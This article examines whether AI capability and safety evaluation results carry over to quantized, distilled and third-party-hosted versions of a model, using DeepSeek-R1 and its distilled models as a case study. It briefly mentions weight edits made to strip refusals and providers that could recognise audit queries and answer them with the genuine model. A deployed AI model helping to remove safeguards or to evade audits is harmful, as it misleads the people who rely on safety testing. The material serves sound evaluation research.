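# Whether AI evaluation results carry over to distilled, quantized and third-party-hosted versions of a model

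## Evaluations, model releases and the copies people run

To evaluate an AI model, evaluators give it a set of prompts, score its replies and report a number. Capability evaluations measure how well the model does a task, such as mathematics or programming. Safety evaluations measure how it behaves in situations where it could do harm, such as how often it refuses to help with a crime. Developers, customers and governments rely on these results to compare models and to decide whether to release, buy or restrict them. But each result comes from one version of a model, run with particular settings, and the people who later use the model often run a different version.

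Many developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who downloads the weights of such an open-weight model can train it further, compress it or sell access to it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files, listed about 3.19 million models on its *Models* page in autumn 2026. The page showed a count, apparently of downloads, of 117,000 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 1.38 million for a compressed copy by an outside group, ISTA-DASLab.

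The *original* is the version that evaluators tested, with the settings they used. A *variant* is any version derived from the original or served in another way. Differences between the two can arise at many points between the developer's release and the user's screen.

### The release, and what further training does to it

Meta published Llama 3.1 8B, which has about eight billion weights, in 2024. According to the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, a download of the model contains four files of weights, a configuration file, default settings for generating text, and files for the tokenizer, which splits text into *tokens*, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes. At 16 bits per weight, the weights take up 14.96 GiB.

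The first change can come before anyone queries the model. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on new data or edit the weights directly, and some people do this to remove a behaviour. The Hugging Face index includes an "abliterated" copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, meaning that its maker tried to remove its tendency to refuse. Nobody would expect the developer's refusal scores to hold for that copy. Most further training is not meant to remove refusals, and its effect on them is harder to predict.

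*Distillation* is further training on the outputs of a stronger model, the *teacher*. The teacher answers a large number of prompts, developers filter the answers (for example, keeping only the correct ones), and a second model learns to reproduce the teacher's text token by token. This second model, usually a smaller one, is the *distilled model*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, describes training six Qwen and Llama models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on about 800,000 samples, with two or three passes through the data.

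A distilled model has different weights from its teacher, and often a different architecture. R1 has 671 billion weights in a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of them, about 37 billion, for any one token. DeepSeek lists the distilled models as dense, meaning that they use every weight for every token, and they range from 1.5 to 70 billion weights. A distilled model learns from its teacher only through the text of the samples, and the rest of its behaviour comes from its own earlier training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is therefore a Llama model trained further on R1's answers, not a small R1, and an evaluation of R1 tests a different network.

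### Rounding the weights

Fifteen gibibytes is too much for most phones and many laptops. *Quantization* shrinks the file by storing weights with fewer bits each, which saves memory and introduces rounding error. The basic method divides each weight by a shared number, the scale, and rounds to the nearest integer. With a weight *w* and a scale *s*,

*q* = round(*w* / *s*)  and  *ŵ* = *s* × *q*,

where *q* is the integer that goes into the file and *ŵ* is the approximate weight that comes back out. Take the weights 0.12, −0.33, 0.70 and 0.04 and a scale of 0.1. Division gives 1.2, −3.3, 7 and 0.4, which round to the integers 1, −3, 7 and 0. Multiplying by 0.1 again gives 0.1, −0.3, 0.7 and 0. The third weight has survived intact, the first two are slightly off, and the last has disappeared. As long as the integers stay within the permitted range, no error can exceed half the scale, here 0.05.

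Four bits can encode sixteen integers, for example −8 to 7, so the scale must be large enough for the biggest weight to fit. A single outlier therefore reduces the precision of every weight that shares its scale. If a weight of 7.0 joined the four above, the scale would have to rise to 1, and the four would round to 0, 0, 1 and 0. Quantization tools limit this loss by splitting the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives 32 weights as the typical block size in llama.cpp's standard formats. Kurt also explains that, under the usual approximation, each extra bit cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter.

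The scales also take up space, so people quote *bits per weight* as an average over everything in the file. For *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) made 4-bit copies of three small chat models. The copies averaged 4.50 bits per weight with blocks of 64 weights and 5.00 with blocks of 32. These figures are consistent with 32 extra bits per block for a scale and an offset.

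GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It holds a model's weights together with descriptive data. In a label such as Q4_K_M, which identifies the quantization method, "Q4" means nominally four bits per weight. "K" refers to a family of formats. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) describes them as grouping weights in blocks of 256, which are divided into blocks of 32. "M" is the medium variant, between a smaller and a larger one. According to llama.cpp, the Q4_K_M version of Llama 3.1 8B averages 4.89 bits per weight and takes up 4.58 GiB, under a third of the 16-bit size. Kaya's Q4_K_M copies of smaller models averaged 5.00 bits per weight, because the method mixes precisions in proportions that depend on the model.

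AWQ and GPTQ, by contrast, are methods for choosing the rounded values. Both first run some sample text through the model. GPTQ then rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining ones to offset the error so far, while AWQ rescales the weights that matter most for the sample text to reduce their rounding error. Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ files have the same layout and the same 4.50 bits per weight as the plain 4-bit ones but contain different numbers. Two GGUF files labeled Q4_K_M can also contain different numbers, because the llama.cpp documentation strongly recommends but does not require an "importance matrix", a file of measurements that guides the rounding.

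Evaluations should therefore test a *build*, meaning a single quantized file of a model, made with one method, format and tool. Kurt produced thirteen builds from a single Llama checkpoint by changing one word in a command. Running someone else's build is as easy. Nari Labs' *Qwen3.8-27B-NariQ-GGUF* page, which offers a third party's build of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives a single command that fetches the file and starts a chat server. Developers also quantize their own models. Qwen's *Collections* page lists a Qwen4 model that Alibaba's own team published in FP8, an 8-bit number format. If evaluators test that file, the original they evaluate is already quantized.

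### From the file to the answer

An *inference engine* is the software that loads the weights and generates text. vLLM and SGLang are common on servers, and llama.cpp and Ollama on personal machines. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide explains that, with a llama.cpp build, the engine converts the rounded weights back to approximate values as it computes. The engine feeds the model tokens, and the *chat template* is the rule that puts a conversation into the exact token format used in the model's training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide compares two chat models trained from the same base, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. The first uses a pair of instruction markers around each user message, and the second uses a label before each turn to name the speaker. The guide warns that performance drops drastically with the wrong markers. If the marker that opens the model's reply is missing, the model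 may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Chat templates are easily lost or mismatched because they are distributed separately from the weights. Someone who imports a model into Amazon Bedrock and wants to use its custom template must also supply the template file, according to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*. DeepSeek slightly changed the configuration and tokenizer files of the Llama and Qwen models it trained and asks users to run them with its settings, so the original Llama files are wrong for the distilled Llama. Even a correct template can vary between runs. Llama's contains a date, which Kaya had to hold constant to keep runs comparable.

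The choice of engine can affect results even when weights and tokens are identical. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which vLLM, SGLang and Hugging Face's Transformers library gave different outputs under nominally matched configurations. The engine may also have to recognise *tool calls*, which are structured outputs requesting that the surrounding software run a function. vLLM extracts these from the generated text with a parser that is often specific to the model. An attempted call can therefore succeed with one parser and fail with another, even when the generated text is identical.

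Sampling settings also vary. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the engine picks one. The *temperature* controls how random that pick is. At zero, the engine always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. DeepSeek recommends running the R1 family at 0.6 with no system prompt (the standing instructions that an application places before the conversation). It warns that temperatures outside the range from 0.5 to 0.7 can cause endless repetition or incoherent output. Evaluators do not agree on a value. The research group Epoch AI compared popular code libraries for running the science test GPQA-Diamond and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0.

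A small test makes it hard to tell how much prompts and temperatures affect scores. When Epoch AI varied both for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so a single run scoring in that range has a standard error of about three points, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the settings.

Many users don't run models themselves but use a *provider*, a company that runs a model and sells access to it. An *endpoint* is one provider's offering of one model, with its own settings, software and filters. Epoch AI sent the same questions to several open models, including Kimi K2, through different providers, and every model's score varied by provider. Some of the variation arose because a few providers cut replies off below the length they advertised.

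Filters sit around the model at this last stage. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which may block a request under its content policy before the model produces any output. On a capability task, an evaluation that scores only final answers will count the block as a model failure. On a safety test, the same block would look like a refusal, but anyone running the weights without the filter would lose that protection even though the model is the same.

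### Three strengths of transfer

A result *transfers* if it stays true of the variant, and how much has to stay true depends on how people use the result. Someone quoting a score needs the variant's score to be within a stated margin of the original's. A buyer choosing between models needs only their ranking to stay the same. A regulator or safety team with a threshold needs the pass/fail verdict to stay the same.

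None of these guarantees the others. Suppose a test measures the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses, with a pass mark of 90 and a margin of five points. Models A and B both have variants.

| Case | A, original → variant | B, original → variant | Scores within 5 points? | Same ranking? | Same verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 → 89 | 91 → 92 | yes | no | no, A now fails |
| 2 | 92 → 80 | 91 → 79 | no | yes | no, both now fail |
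| 3 | 99 → 91 | 96 → 95 | no, A drops 8 | no | yes |

In the first case, small changes in the scores reverse the ranking and make a model that had passed fail. In the third, A started far enough above the pass mark that it still passes after a large drop, but it now ranks behind B.

If no score moves by more than *m* points between the original model and a copy, the copy will also pass whenever the original clears the pass mark by more than *m*. The order of two models is safe whenever more than 2*m* points separate them, since one may fall while the other rises. Zhu and colleagues use the example of two models that score 62 and 58. Even if *m* is three points, which is strict by most standards, their order could reverse, because the scores could become 59 and 61.

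Failing to find a difference doesn't show that a score has stayed within a margin, because small tests detect few differences. Kaya requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the change to lie within five points of zero. One 4-bit Llama build met this criterion when an AI judge labelled all 562 pairs of replies, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. On a smaller sample labelled by hand, the estimated change was only 0.7 points, but the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, too wide to rule out a large change in either direction.

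### Shift and churn

All of this concerns totals, which can stay the same even when individual results change. Suppose an original model and a variant each answer the same 100 prompts, and a judge marks each reply as a refusal or not. The verdicts differ on 10 prompts. On five of them the original refused and the variant complied, and on the other five the reverse happened. The *churn*, the share of prompts whose verdict differs in either direction, is 10%. The *shift*, the difference in their refusal rates, is zero. If the 10 prompts had split eight to two, churn would still be 10%, but the shift would be six percentage points. The size of the shift can never exceed the churn, so low churn guarantees a small shift, but the shift can be small or large when churn is high.

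In real models, as in the even split, changes in verdict mostly cancel out. Kaya compared 8-bit builds of three chat models with their 16-bit originals, using harmful requests with the first words of a compliant reply already filled in. Verdicts changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but the net shifts were +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, none distinguishable from zero. Rerunning the original reproduced the same text every time for the two models checked, so chance in the software did not cause the changes. Kaya's explanation is that many of these replies are close to the line between complying and refusing, so a tiny rounding error can change an early token and, with it, the rest of the reply.

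Researchers knew that quantization could change a model's answers with little effect on its accuracy before they applied this to safety testing. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six ways of quantizing models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they called "flips". Including answers that changed from one wrong option to another would have raised the count by another 20 to 40%.

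The gains roughly match the losses even though a multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to how firmly a model holds its answers. They measured the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices and found that it was wider when the model was right. Wrong answers are more often close calls, so rounding error changes more of them. In a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama 2 70B, 9.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.8% of the right ones. Some of the changed wrong answers become correct, which roughly offsets the right answers that become wrong. Later work has continued to measure these flips. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes a study that tracked them across 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models.

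Researchers disagree about how to interpret churn. Dutta and colleagues treat it as a sign of damage that accuracy scores don't capture. They argue that a compressed copy is supposed to stand in for the original, so evaluations should measure how far it departs from the original. They also found that copies with many flips did worse in open-ended conversation, though that finding rests on 80 two-turn questions judged by GPT-4. Kaya treats churn as background, because 8-bit rounding produces plenty of it without changing any rate, and counts only a shift in the rate as an effect. Kaya's reading seems better for a published refusal rate, because the published number still describes the variant if the rate has not changed.

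An unchanged overall refusal rate is a poor guide for anyone who relies on a model refusing particular prompts. Suppose a developer finds 20 jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and trains the model until it refuses all 20. A variant with the same refusal rate as the original on a large test set may still comply with two or three of them if it also refuses a few other prompts that the original would have answered.

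## Three views on whether results carry over

Someone who has an evaluation of the original model and wants to use a variant can assume that the result still holds, test the variant as if it were a new model, or check that the two behave alike and then reuse the old result. Each approach has defenders, though few follow it strictly.

### Presume that results transfer

Makers and sellers of quantized models often assume that results carry over, usually in a line or two of the model card, the page that describes a model on Hugging Face. 6block writes on the card for its *Qwen3 8B FP8* that the 8-bit build "reproduces the base model's behavior at reduced precision" and calls it a drop-in replacement. The provider of VIDRAFT's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8* describes the weights it serves as "unmodified in behaviour". Qwen's own team sometimes reports the original model's scores in place of the quantized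 version's. Its card for the 8-bit version of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct has a long table of benchmark scores, which Qwen notes are from the 16-bit model before quantization.

The argument for this practice is that quantization only rounds the weights, without training the model further, so the copy should compute nearly the same function. The maker of *Qwen3.8-27B · INT8 W8A16 · BF16 MTP* calls the build a numerical quantization and "not a fine-tune", and refers readers to Qwen's card for evaluations. The largest study on this side, *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024), tested quantized copies of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Text from the larger copies stayed close to the originals' wording and sentence structure, while text from the smaller ones varied in structure but kept the meaning.

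Average scores also barely move under moderate compression. After more than 500,000 evaluations, Kurtić and colleagues called FP8 "effectively lossless". More recently, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compared an FP8 copy with the 16-bit original on 32 benchmarks. The copy did better on 17 and worse on 15, with an average difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point. In its *LLM quantization guide* (2026), Red Hat answers the question of whether quantization makes a model dumber with "Done correctly, essentially no." Red Hat has an interest in that answer because it publishes quantized models, sells software for running them and employs Kurtić, but the answer rests on extensive measurements.

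Large losses do occur, but defenders of the presumption blame them on poorly made copies. Kurtić and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an 8-bit integer copy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 10 points below the FP8 copy on a set of hard benchmarks. With better tuning, they cut the gap to 0.7 points. Other failures are too obvious to mislead anyone for long. Kaya dropped one GPTQ build from the study because it predicted ordinary text so badly.

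The last premise is that testing every copy would cost too much. Hugging Face counted 575 quantized versions of a single Qwen model, according to the page for one person's build of it, Chungulus's *Qwen3.8-27B FP8*. Each version can run on several engines with many settings. Even Kurtić and colleagues, with Red Hat's resources, skipped a long-context test of their largest model because it was "prohibitively expensive". If a copy computes nearly the same function, keeps its scores and fails mainly through mistakes that people find and fix, it seems reasonable to apply the original's results to any competently made copy until someone has a specific reason for doubt.

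Because of the cost, nobody can test everything. That is a reason to presume that results carry over, but not evidence that they do. The condition "done correctly" is also hard to confirm without testing. Kurtić and colleagues found that one 8-bit integer recipe worked on the smallest and largest Llama models but noticeably lowered the accuracy of the middle one. They had measured the loss, so they could add a step to repair it, but a user who downloads a stranger's build has no such measurement. Red Hat itself advises readers to validate accuracy on real benchmarks, so its position is closer to expecting transfer and then confirming it than to the one-line assurances on many model cards.

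### Test every version

The opposing argument starts from the fact that people always use a particular build or endpoint. In *Token Arena*, a benchmark of commercial endpoints, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) write that the same model name on different providers "is not the same product". They count a different numerical precision, decoding setting or region as a separate endpoint, even with the same provider. They found differences in accuracy, speed and price between endpoints with the same model name, and conclude that evaluations should report on endpoints, not models.

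Many teams first check whether a compressed model still writes well, and test its safety later or only if something looks wrong. Kadadekar (2026) argues in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* that this order is sound only if good quality reliably indicates intact safety. An average correlation is not enough, because a team relies on the relation for one particular build. The relation has to hold for every model family and quantization method, and the quality check must not pass builds whose safety has worsened. Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than two points while its refusals of harmful requests fall by at least ten, and found nine among 45 quantized builds. A build whose quality and safety both collapse is less of a worry, since the quality check would catch it. Kadadekar concludes that "retained quality cannot waive direct safety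 evaluation" and that teams should run both kinds of test in parallel.

A defender of the presumption could accept this and look for a better warning sign than quality. Kaya tried two obvious candidates, the number of bits per weight and the likelihood that a build assigns to the original's replies, but neither predicted which 4-bit builds would change their refusal behaviour. Kaya found that the direction of a change depends on the specific rounding error, which differs between builds, so a result for one 4-bit build is weak evidence about another. Kaya concludes that "each build has to be compared with its original".

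Kaya wants a comparison on the same prompts, which takes much less work than repeating everything the developer did, and recommends 8-bit builds where memory allows because none of them shifted significantly. Kadadekar wants direct tests of refusal and other safety behaviour, but limits the claim to models of up to about seven billion parameters, English prompts and single-turn conversations. Gao and colleagues measured abilities, speed, price and estimated energy use, so their main results support testing each endpoint but don't show that safety differs between endpoints.

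The cost objection is weaker if the maker of a build tests it once and publishes the results with the file. Some makers already do part of this. Chungulus stores reports on text generation, image input and tool use alongside the build, and tells users that the build's quality is established only for the exact revision and software listed. In a guide to quantizing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, NVIDIA instead says users should evaluate the result for their intended use before deploying it.

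A harder problem for anyone who tests versions separately is deciding which differences are too small to count, which requires evidence about their effects. If every difference in precision, settings or region makes a new product, a software update may do so too, and a provider can install one overnight. A test result could not then be assumed to hold the next day. Gao and colleagues respond by repeating a short set of tests every day and a full set every week, but between tests they too have to presume that results carry over.

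### Verify sameness, then carry the results over

That evidence could come from comparing the variant with the original directly. Suppose the two produce every possible reply to every prompt with the same probabilities. Then any score that an evaluator computes from their replies has the same expected value for both. Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that a version gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and let *g*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 if it is not. The expected refusal rate is

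*R* = average over prompts *x* of Σ π(*y* | *x*) *g*(*x*, *y*), summing over all replies *y*.

If π is the same for both versions, so is *R*, whether *g* marks correct answers, insults or a behaviour nobody has yet thought to measure. One successful check that π is the same would therefore show that all evaluation results for the original, past and future, also apply to the other version. This makes the approach attractive to anyone without the resources to repeat every evaluation.

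Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, turn this idea into a statistical test for open-weight models behind a provider's interface. Their null hypothesis is that, with the same settings, π is identical for the provider's model and a trusted local copy on all prompts. They want the test to need few queries, since each one costs money. They also want its prompts to resemble ordinary traffic, since a dishonest provider that recognised the test could answer it with the genuine model.

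Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, worries that users cannot tell a weakness of the model from a fault in the way someone runs it. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users kept reporting odd benchmark scores after the release of K2 Thinking, and wrong decoding settings caused a significant portion of the cases. The company then found widespread differences between its own service and other providers, so it publishes reference scores and a set of checks that providers can run against them. The checks took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot also works with the developers of inference engines to fix the causes of failures.

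Such a check needs a reference run under the same conditions, because comparing against published scores can mislead. On a model card hosted by the provider FriendliAI, the maker of an 8-bit build reports that it scored 84.5% on 304 visual mathematics problems, while the 16-bit original scored 86.2% in the maker's own setup. Qwen's published figure for the original is 90.0%, so most of the 5.5-point gap between that figure and the 8-bit score came from differences in testing.

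Strict sameness is also more than most users need. A quantized copy almost never has exactly the original's probabilities, so a sensitive enough test will reject it even if its refusal rate is unchanged. Users could instead require approximate sameness, which limits how much the refusal rates can differ. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the two versions on a prompt, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of replies. Their refusal rates cannot differ by more than the average of *d* over the test's prompts. But small differences accumulate over a long reply. If the versions differ by at most 0.001 at each token, the bound for a 500-token reply is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.39. The true difference may be far smaller, but a bound of 39 percentage points is too loose to be useful. The case for carrying results over after an approximate match therefore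 has to rest on experience with real variants rather than on proof.

### What divides the views

Some of the disagreement depends on what counts as a copy. *Deployment ready reasoning quantized DeepSeek R1 models*, an announcement by Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), covers quantized versions of the distilled Qwen and Llama models, not of R1 itself. The near-perfect "accuracy recovery" it reports for most 8-bit versions compares them with the unquantized distilled models, not with R1. The strongest premise of presumed transfer, that a copy computes nearly the same function, doesn't apply between R1 and a distilled model because they are different networks, and they would also fail a strict check for sameness. Anyone who wants to apply R1's results to a distilled model therefore needs another argument, for example that training on R1's answers passes on the behaviour in question.

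The main dispute about quantized copies is whether stable ability implies stable safety. Kurtić and colleagues tested knowledge, mathematics, code, chat and long documents, but not refusals of harmful requests. Using their results as evidence about safety requires assuming that rounding error affects ability and safety alike. Kadadekar and Kaya give reasons to doubt this assumption, but they don't settle the matter for someone who trusts benchmark accuracy, because Kadadekar's quality scores measure coherence and similarity of wording, and Kaya ran no task benchmark. The strongest evidence against the assumption would be builds that keep their accuracy on ordinary tasks but refuse more or less often than the original model.

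For hosted models, whether results carry over depends largely on whether the differences are temporary bugs. If many of them are, Moonshot's work with engine developers makes sense, since one fix in shared software helps every provider that installs it. But Gao and colleagues point out that some providers deliberately sell faster, lower-precision versions, and fixing bugs won't remove those differences. Even bugs may matter for longer than the presumption allows. If each new model and engine release brings new ones, users can always face some unfixed bug, even though each one is eventually fixed.

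The choice between verifying a copy and testing it again depends on whether a quick check can find the changes that matter. Moonshot's checks cover settings, images, mathematics, tool calls and programming, so a provider could pass all of them even if its copy's refusals had changed. Kadadekar built a quick screen from the wording of refusals, and it flagged every dangerous build in the study. But Kadadekar calibrated it on the same builds, warns that it needs recalibration elsewhere, and uses it only to decide which builds to test first, not to declare any build safe. An ideal check would ignore the harmless wording changes that almost every quantized copy produces but catch a change in refusals even when everything else looks normal.

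## From DeepSeek-R1 to the distilled Qwen and Llama models

Whether R1's results hold for its six distilled models depends on which behaviours distillation passed on. That depends on which samples DeepSeek used and when it collected them during R1's training. People often don't ask whether the results hold, because DeepSeek released the models as one series and put "R1" in every name.

### How DeepSeek made them

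According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the full set has 804,745 samples. About 49% are mathematics, 26% are code, 22% are "general" material such as writing, factual questions and translation, and the rest are science and logic. DeepSeek gave the distilled models no further training. It skipped reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the better-graded answers more likely. DeepSeek thought it could raise the scores substantially but wanted to show what distillation could do alone.

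R1 itself went through two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first mainly rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and code. DeepSeek then trained its own base model on the 800,000 samples, and a second round added rewards for helpful and harmless replies. The company trained a separate model to grade harmlessness, using 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe.

This order matters for safety because, according to DeepSeek's fuller account of the data, none of the samples came from the finished R1, the model that outsiders test. DeepSeek's appendix on distillation, by contrast, describes them as R1's output. In the fuller account, about 600,000 reasoning samples came from a copy of the model saved after the first round, before any reward for harmlessness. For the rest, DeepSeek reused parts of the training data of DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model, and added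 new material. V3's data may have included refusals of harmful requests, but DeepSeek does not mention any.

The second round raised R1's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, only from 78.1% to 79.8%. On ArenaHard, where an AI judge compares replies to open-ended prompts, R1's score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The distilled models did not go through this round, so R1's mathematical ability should have transferred to them better than anything R1 learned in it, including harmlessness.

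Five of the six starting models were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Meta had already trained the sixth, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

### Mathematics and science scores

DeepSeek tested R1 and the distilled models on the same benchmarks. For each question, it sampled 64 answers on AIME and GPQA Diamond and 16 on MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, then reported the average percentage correct.

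| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
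| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The gap between R1 and its distilled models varies by test, so a distilled model's scores can't be estimated by lowering R1's by a fixed number of points or a fixed percentage. Qwen 32B is three points behind R1 on MATH-500 but more than nine behind on GPQA Diamond. The smallest model's score is 86% of R1's on MATH-500 but only 36% on AIME. MATH-500 is so easy for these models that it shows little of the difference between them. The ranking of the distilled models also depends on the test, since Qwen 32B scores higher than Llama 70B on AIME but lower on GPQA Diamond.

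Distillation did pass on much of R1's ability, though. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B, the starting model for the distilled Qwen 32B, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of the samples. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, while the distilled one scored 72.6%. The kind of problem-solving that fills the samples passed on best. The distilled Qwen 1.5B beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME (28.9% to 9.3%) but lost to it on GPQA Diamond (33.8% to 49.9%), probably because GPQA Diamond requires scientific knowledge, which a model of that size has less room to store and the samples barely cover.

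### China Unicom's safety tests

DeepSeek reported five benchmarks for the distilled models, all in mathematics, science or code. In March 2025, Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom, a Chinese telecommunications company, tested the models' safety in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). They used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark with two parts. In the first, the model answers multiple-choice questions about which content or conduct is risky in five areas, including discrimination and commercial violations. In the second, it receives risky questions that it ought to decline, and the team measures how often it refuses, responds responsibly and gives a harmful reply.

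The team compared each distilled model with a chat model of the same family and size. The table lists the chat model's percentage first and the distilled model's second.

| Model | Identifies risky content | Refuses risky questions | Gives harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.50 → 54.44 | 58.96 → 58.96 | 15.77 → 7.13 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.01 → 66.50 | 64.15 → 60.48 | 7.13 → 3.02 |
| Llama 8B | 69.18 → 76.45 | 60.69 → 59.40 | 3.67 → 3.02 |
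| Qwen 14B | 91.64 → 81.88 | 63.93 → 59.40 | 0.00 → 1.30 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.68 → 82.13 | 63.71 → 62.85 | 0.00 → 0.86 |
| Llama 70B | 87.43 → 82.58 | 52.48 → 55.08 | 6.91 → 3.46 |

Four of the six distilled models did worse than the chat model at identifying risky content. All six did worse on discrimination, where Qwen 7B fell by 25 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation tends to reduce safety. They suggest that Llama 8B improved because the samples contain many Chinese instructions, which Llama's earlier training lacked.

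The second part of the benchmark gives less support to that conclusion. The percentages imply about 463 risky questions. With that many, chance alone can make two refusal rates near 60% differ by about six points, if the sets of replies are treated as independent. None of the six changes in refusal rate is that large. A question-by-question comparison could detect smaller changes. Harmful replies became rarer in four models and more common in two, rising from none to about six in one and about four in the other.

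The comparison itself also has a problem. Zhang and colleagues describe the chat models as the ones that DeepSeek distilled into, so they read each row as before and after. For example, they name Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the starting point of the distilled Qwen 14B, whereas DeepSeek lists the base model, Qwen2.5-14B. The same mismatch affects every model except Llama 70B. In those five rows, the chat model and the distilled model were trained separately from the same base model, the first by Alibaba or Meta and the second by DeepSeek. Qwen 14B's fall from 91.64% to 81.88% means that the distilled model learned less about risky content from DeepSeek's samples than the chat model did from Alibaba's training, not that distillation erased anything. The comparison can still help someone choose between the two models, but it provides little evidence about what distillation does to an existing safeguard.

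Only the Llama 70B row compares the same model before and after distillation, and its results are mixed. Identification fell by nearly five points, far more than chance would explain on roughly 1,570 multiple-choice questions. Refusals rose slightly, and the rate of harmful replies halved. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a more consistent loss, with a distilled R1 model doing worse in every safety test than the safety-trained model it came from. Both findings can be right because the tests differ, but together they rule out any simple generalization about how distillation affects refusals.

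### The distilled models against R1

Anyone who wants to reuse R1's safety results needs a different comparison, between each distilled model and R1. A companion paper makes this possible. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, ran the same benchmark on the full R1. It identified risky content in 71.41% of the questions, refused 67.60% of the risky questions and gave no harmful replies. (The paper's text has 71.14% for the first figure, but the scores for the five areas add up to 71.41%.)

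R1's results don't carry over to the distilled models. Four of the six beat R1 at identifying risky content, three by more than ten points. But all six refused less often than R1, by between 5 and 13 points, and only Qwen 32B's gap is small enough to be chance. All six also gave some harmful replies. The gap in responsible answers was wider, with R1 at 67.17% and the distilled models between 47% and 54%. A regulator who relied on R1's results would underrate most of the distilled models at identifying risky content and overrate all six at refusing and answering responsibly.

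Their lead in identifying risky content may partly reflect how R1 answers. Most of the lead comes from two areas, discrimination and "violation of values", which includes political questions. When asked whether a forum post about a disputed reef incited separatism, R1 recited the Chinese government's position and chose neither option. Zhang and colleagues call this response safe but list it among R1's bad cases. If the scoring counted such replies as wrong, R1's low score understates how well it recognises risky content.

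On several of these measures, the distilled models look more like DeepSeek-V3 than R1. V3 scored 84.17% on identification, and the three largest distilled models scored about 82%. V3 refused 59.83% of the risky questions, and the six distilled models refused between 55% and 63%. This fits how the distilled models were trained, since some of their training samples came from V3's data and they did not get R1's final round of training. But the chat models from Alibaba and Meta refused at similar rates, and V3 gave responsible answers more often than any distilled model, so these results aren't proof. Running the benchmark on R1 as it was before the final round would be a better test.

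R1's good results on harmful replies also depend on the benchmark. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, and found some evidence that it was much less safe than V3. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. A distilled model could hardly do worse than its teacher on a test like that. The size and even the direction of the gap between teacher and distilled model therefore depend on the evaluation, so a gap measured on one benchmark can't be used to correct scores on another.

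### A test of the 70B model under R1's name

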